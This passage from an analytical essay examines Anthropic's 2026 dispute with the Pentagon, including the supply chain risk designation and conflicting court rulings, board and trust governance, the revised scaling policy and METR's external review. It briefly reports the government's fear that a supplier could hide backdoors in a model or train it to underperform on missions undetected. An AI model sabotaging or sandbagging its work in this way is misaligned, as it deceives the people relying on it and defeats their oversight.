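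His post on 27 February went much further than the law allowed, telling every company doing business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal letter was narrower, as Amodei (2026) told customers the day after it arrived in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. Justice Department lawyers later confirmed in court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. They said the designation would not even stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note from the law firm Wiley.

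The threat was still expensive. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with the company. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would have been 20 times the contract's yearly value. A company that refuses a powerful customer can therefore lose far more revenue than that customer provides.

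### The government's case and the courts

The Pentagon worried that a supplier could tamper with a model before delivering it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote in a four-page memo that an AI model was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers argued that models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to check the way it checks hardware, Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge*. A supplier that disapproves of a mission could in principle train its model to perform badly at it, and tests might not reveal this.

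Michael also said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. A commander has good reason not to want to depend on a phone call to a software company. Michael objected, too, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

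Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but found little evidence that it feared sabotage. Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. On 4 March, after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, its model for finding software flaws. This work is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company was a saboteur.

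Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, but she rejected its separate argument that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional powers.

The Washington court considered a second designation, under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains.

| | California district court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law used for the designation | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
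| Emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Officials retaliated against public criticism | Officials could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter its model |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the appeals court's decision that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The decision let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

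The two courts applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about the Constitution, largely because they trusted officials to different degrees. In April, the Washington court described the likely harm as financial and limited to "a single private company", and weighed it against having judges manage military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

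Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

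### Did Liddell's connection help?

At first glance, Anthropic's history strongly contradicts the prediction about contracts, but it isn't good evidence about Liddell's effect. Before it had a former official on its board, Anthropic became the first major AI lab on the military's classified networks, passed an 18-month security vetting and won its $200 million agreement. It lost the work after Liddell joined, but the Pentagon had made its demand months before he did.

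The evidence doesn't support the prediction about leniency either. According to Anthropic, the government had never before publicly given an American company this designation. The Commerce Department's order in June came from a different part of the government and concerned a technical flaw, so it was not simply a continuation of the dispute over weapons and surveillance.

Liddell's connections may have been to the wrong people. He had worked for Trump, but mostly with an earlier team, and neither Hegseth nor Michael had served with him in the first Trump White House. Connections can lose value when power changes hands, and his may have done so even though the president was the same. Trump also announced the ban himself, so a friend lower down in the White House probably could not have stopped it.

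One case also cannot show what would have happened without Liddell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab that refuses the Pentagon has a 90 percent chance of punishment without a useful connection and a 70 percent chance with one. Someone who began with no idea whether Liddell's connection was useful should, after the ban, put the chance that it was at

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.90) = 44 percent,

which is only slightly below 50. If a useful connection would have cut the chance of punishment to 10 percent, the same calculation gives 10 percent. So the case is good evidence against the idea that a former White House official gives a lab reliable protection, but weak evidence against a modest effect.

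Relations with part of the government improved in the spring. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April for talks that the company called productive, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. Liddell could have helped to arrange the talks, but no public evidence connects him to them. Mythos is enough to explain the improvement, since agencies that defend computer networks had an obvious reason to want it.

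Former officials who were not on Anthropic's board also helped it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting it in the Washington case, as did a group of former national security officials. Some of them may have had more influence on a question about the military than Liddell did. A lab can have influential allies without appointing them as directors, which makes the value of a board seat harder to measure.

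The dispute may also have changed what Anthropic's directors expect from a political connection. Under the decision rule for releasing a model, a connection encourages a lab to take risks only if the directors believe the connection will make a failure less damaging to the lab. After February and June, Anthropic's directors had little reason to believe theirs would.

### Who chooses the directors

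Whether Liddell can resist the managers depends partly on who can remove him. loops set out how the seven seats worked in October 2026, before the planned share sale.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of common shares | 2 | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Holders of voting preferred shares | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy |

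If the trust chose Liddell, the people who selected him had no shares in the company. That is some evidence against the idea that managers gave him the seat just to gain access to the White House, though managers could have suggested him to the trust.

The trust has the right to appoint a majority of the board, but until it fills its vacant fourth seat, its appointees are three of the six directors and cannot outvote the others. If those three wanted to delay a model and the other three did not, Dario Amodei would break the tie as chief executive.

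Anthropic designed the trust to gain power gradually. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust would choose one of five directors at first and three later, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of some important decisions and elect their own successors. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check every condition on the trustees' power.

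The share sale would strengthen the founders. Under the S-1, a single special share would give them their 50.1 percent of the votes and let them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees would receive another special class of share, which they could use to vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Employees who care about safety might refuse to help the founders do so, but many also own stock, so a delay that protects the public could cost them money.

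Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board, and her brother Dario is chief executive. Ex-military directors had no detectable effect on dismissals when one person held both jobs, an arrangement Anthropic formally avoids. But a director who wanted to challenge Dario Amodei would still need a hearing from his sister and co-founder. The prediction that connected directors monitor managers more closely also depended on committee power, and Anthropic named no committee for Liddell when it appointed him.

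### Trustees and a move into management

Several trustees have closer ties to government than most of the directors. Richard Fontaine became a trustee in 2025, before the dispute. The former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026 and the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October, both too late to have influenced the February refusal.

The S-1 lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust is meant to have, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in October had spent their career mainly in AI safety. Mowshowitz thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees need to recognise a director who could tell a serious test from an easy one, though they do not need to test models themselves. Stubbs's scientific training may help with that.

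Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was a trustee before he became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. When he joined the trust, its chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said that Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs would help it deal with governments' growing use of AI, according to Anthropic. As a trustee, he helped choose directors who supervise the chief executive, and he is now part of the management that those directors supervise.

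Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", but a trustee who hopes for a well-paid job at the company has a financial interest even without owning shares. There is no evidence that Cuéllar sought the job while he was choosing directors. Making trustees wait a year or two before joining the company would remove the doubt, but it would also keep useful people out of the company. Cuéllar's departure left the trust with four members in October, although Anthropic designed it for five.

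### The revised safety policy

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the firm promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

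Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. It said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had acted slowly and shifted their attention towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought some of the strongest safeguards would be very hard for one developer to provide alone.

These are serious arguments, since a lab that stops alone may only let a less careful competitor take the lead. But the change also removed the commitment that could have slowed Anthropic's growth the most. The S-1 is consistent with this change. Mowshowitz interpreted it to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too.

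Competition between labs explains Anthropic's decisions better than military pressure does, despite the shared date. The talks that Lin described were about how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic kept the two limits that the Pentagon wanted it to drop. The promise it loosened, about training and releasing models, was not part of those talks.

The revision is also hard to attribute to Liddell. He had been a director for 11 days, and the company must have started work on the document before then. Under the policy, the board approves changes after consulting the trust, so he may well have voted on the revision, but no published record gives individual votes. Even a vote in favour would be little evidence of his influence if the other directors had already agreed.

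### METR's reviews and the redactions

The new policy put more weight on published risk reports and outside review, and METR's work in November 2026 was an early test of both. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

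The difference matters for safety because the policy adds extra rules once AI-driven progress is fast enough. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met that threshold. METR may have hastened the announcement, but the company had already warned in October that it was close.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If faster progress is dangerous, keeping this evidence from rivals is a reasonable precaution. It also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more, because both lead to the same redactions. METR had seen the evidence itself, so the redactions limited only what the public could check. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's estimate without giving the details to competitors.

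Studies of other industries found that politically connected companies volunteer less information, but it is unclear whether the redactions are an example of this. Anthropic also let METR examine internal data and publish a criticism of its risk report, which a secretive company would be unlikely to do. METR had made no similar assessment before Liddell joined, so there are no earlier redactions to compare these with.

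No public evidence ties the redactions or the August report's low estimate to Liddell or any other director. But Liddell's financial background gives him a particular reason to ask about that estimate. A company preparing to sell shares can be sued if it misleads investors about important risks, and a former chief financial officer would know to check whether the risk report, the S-1 and the evidence METR saw were consistent.
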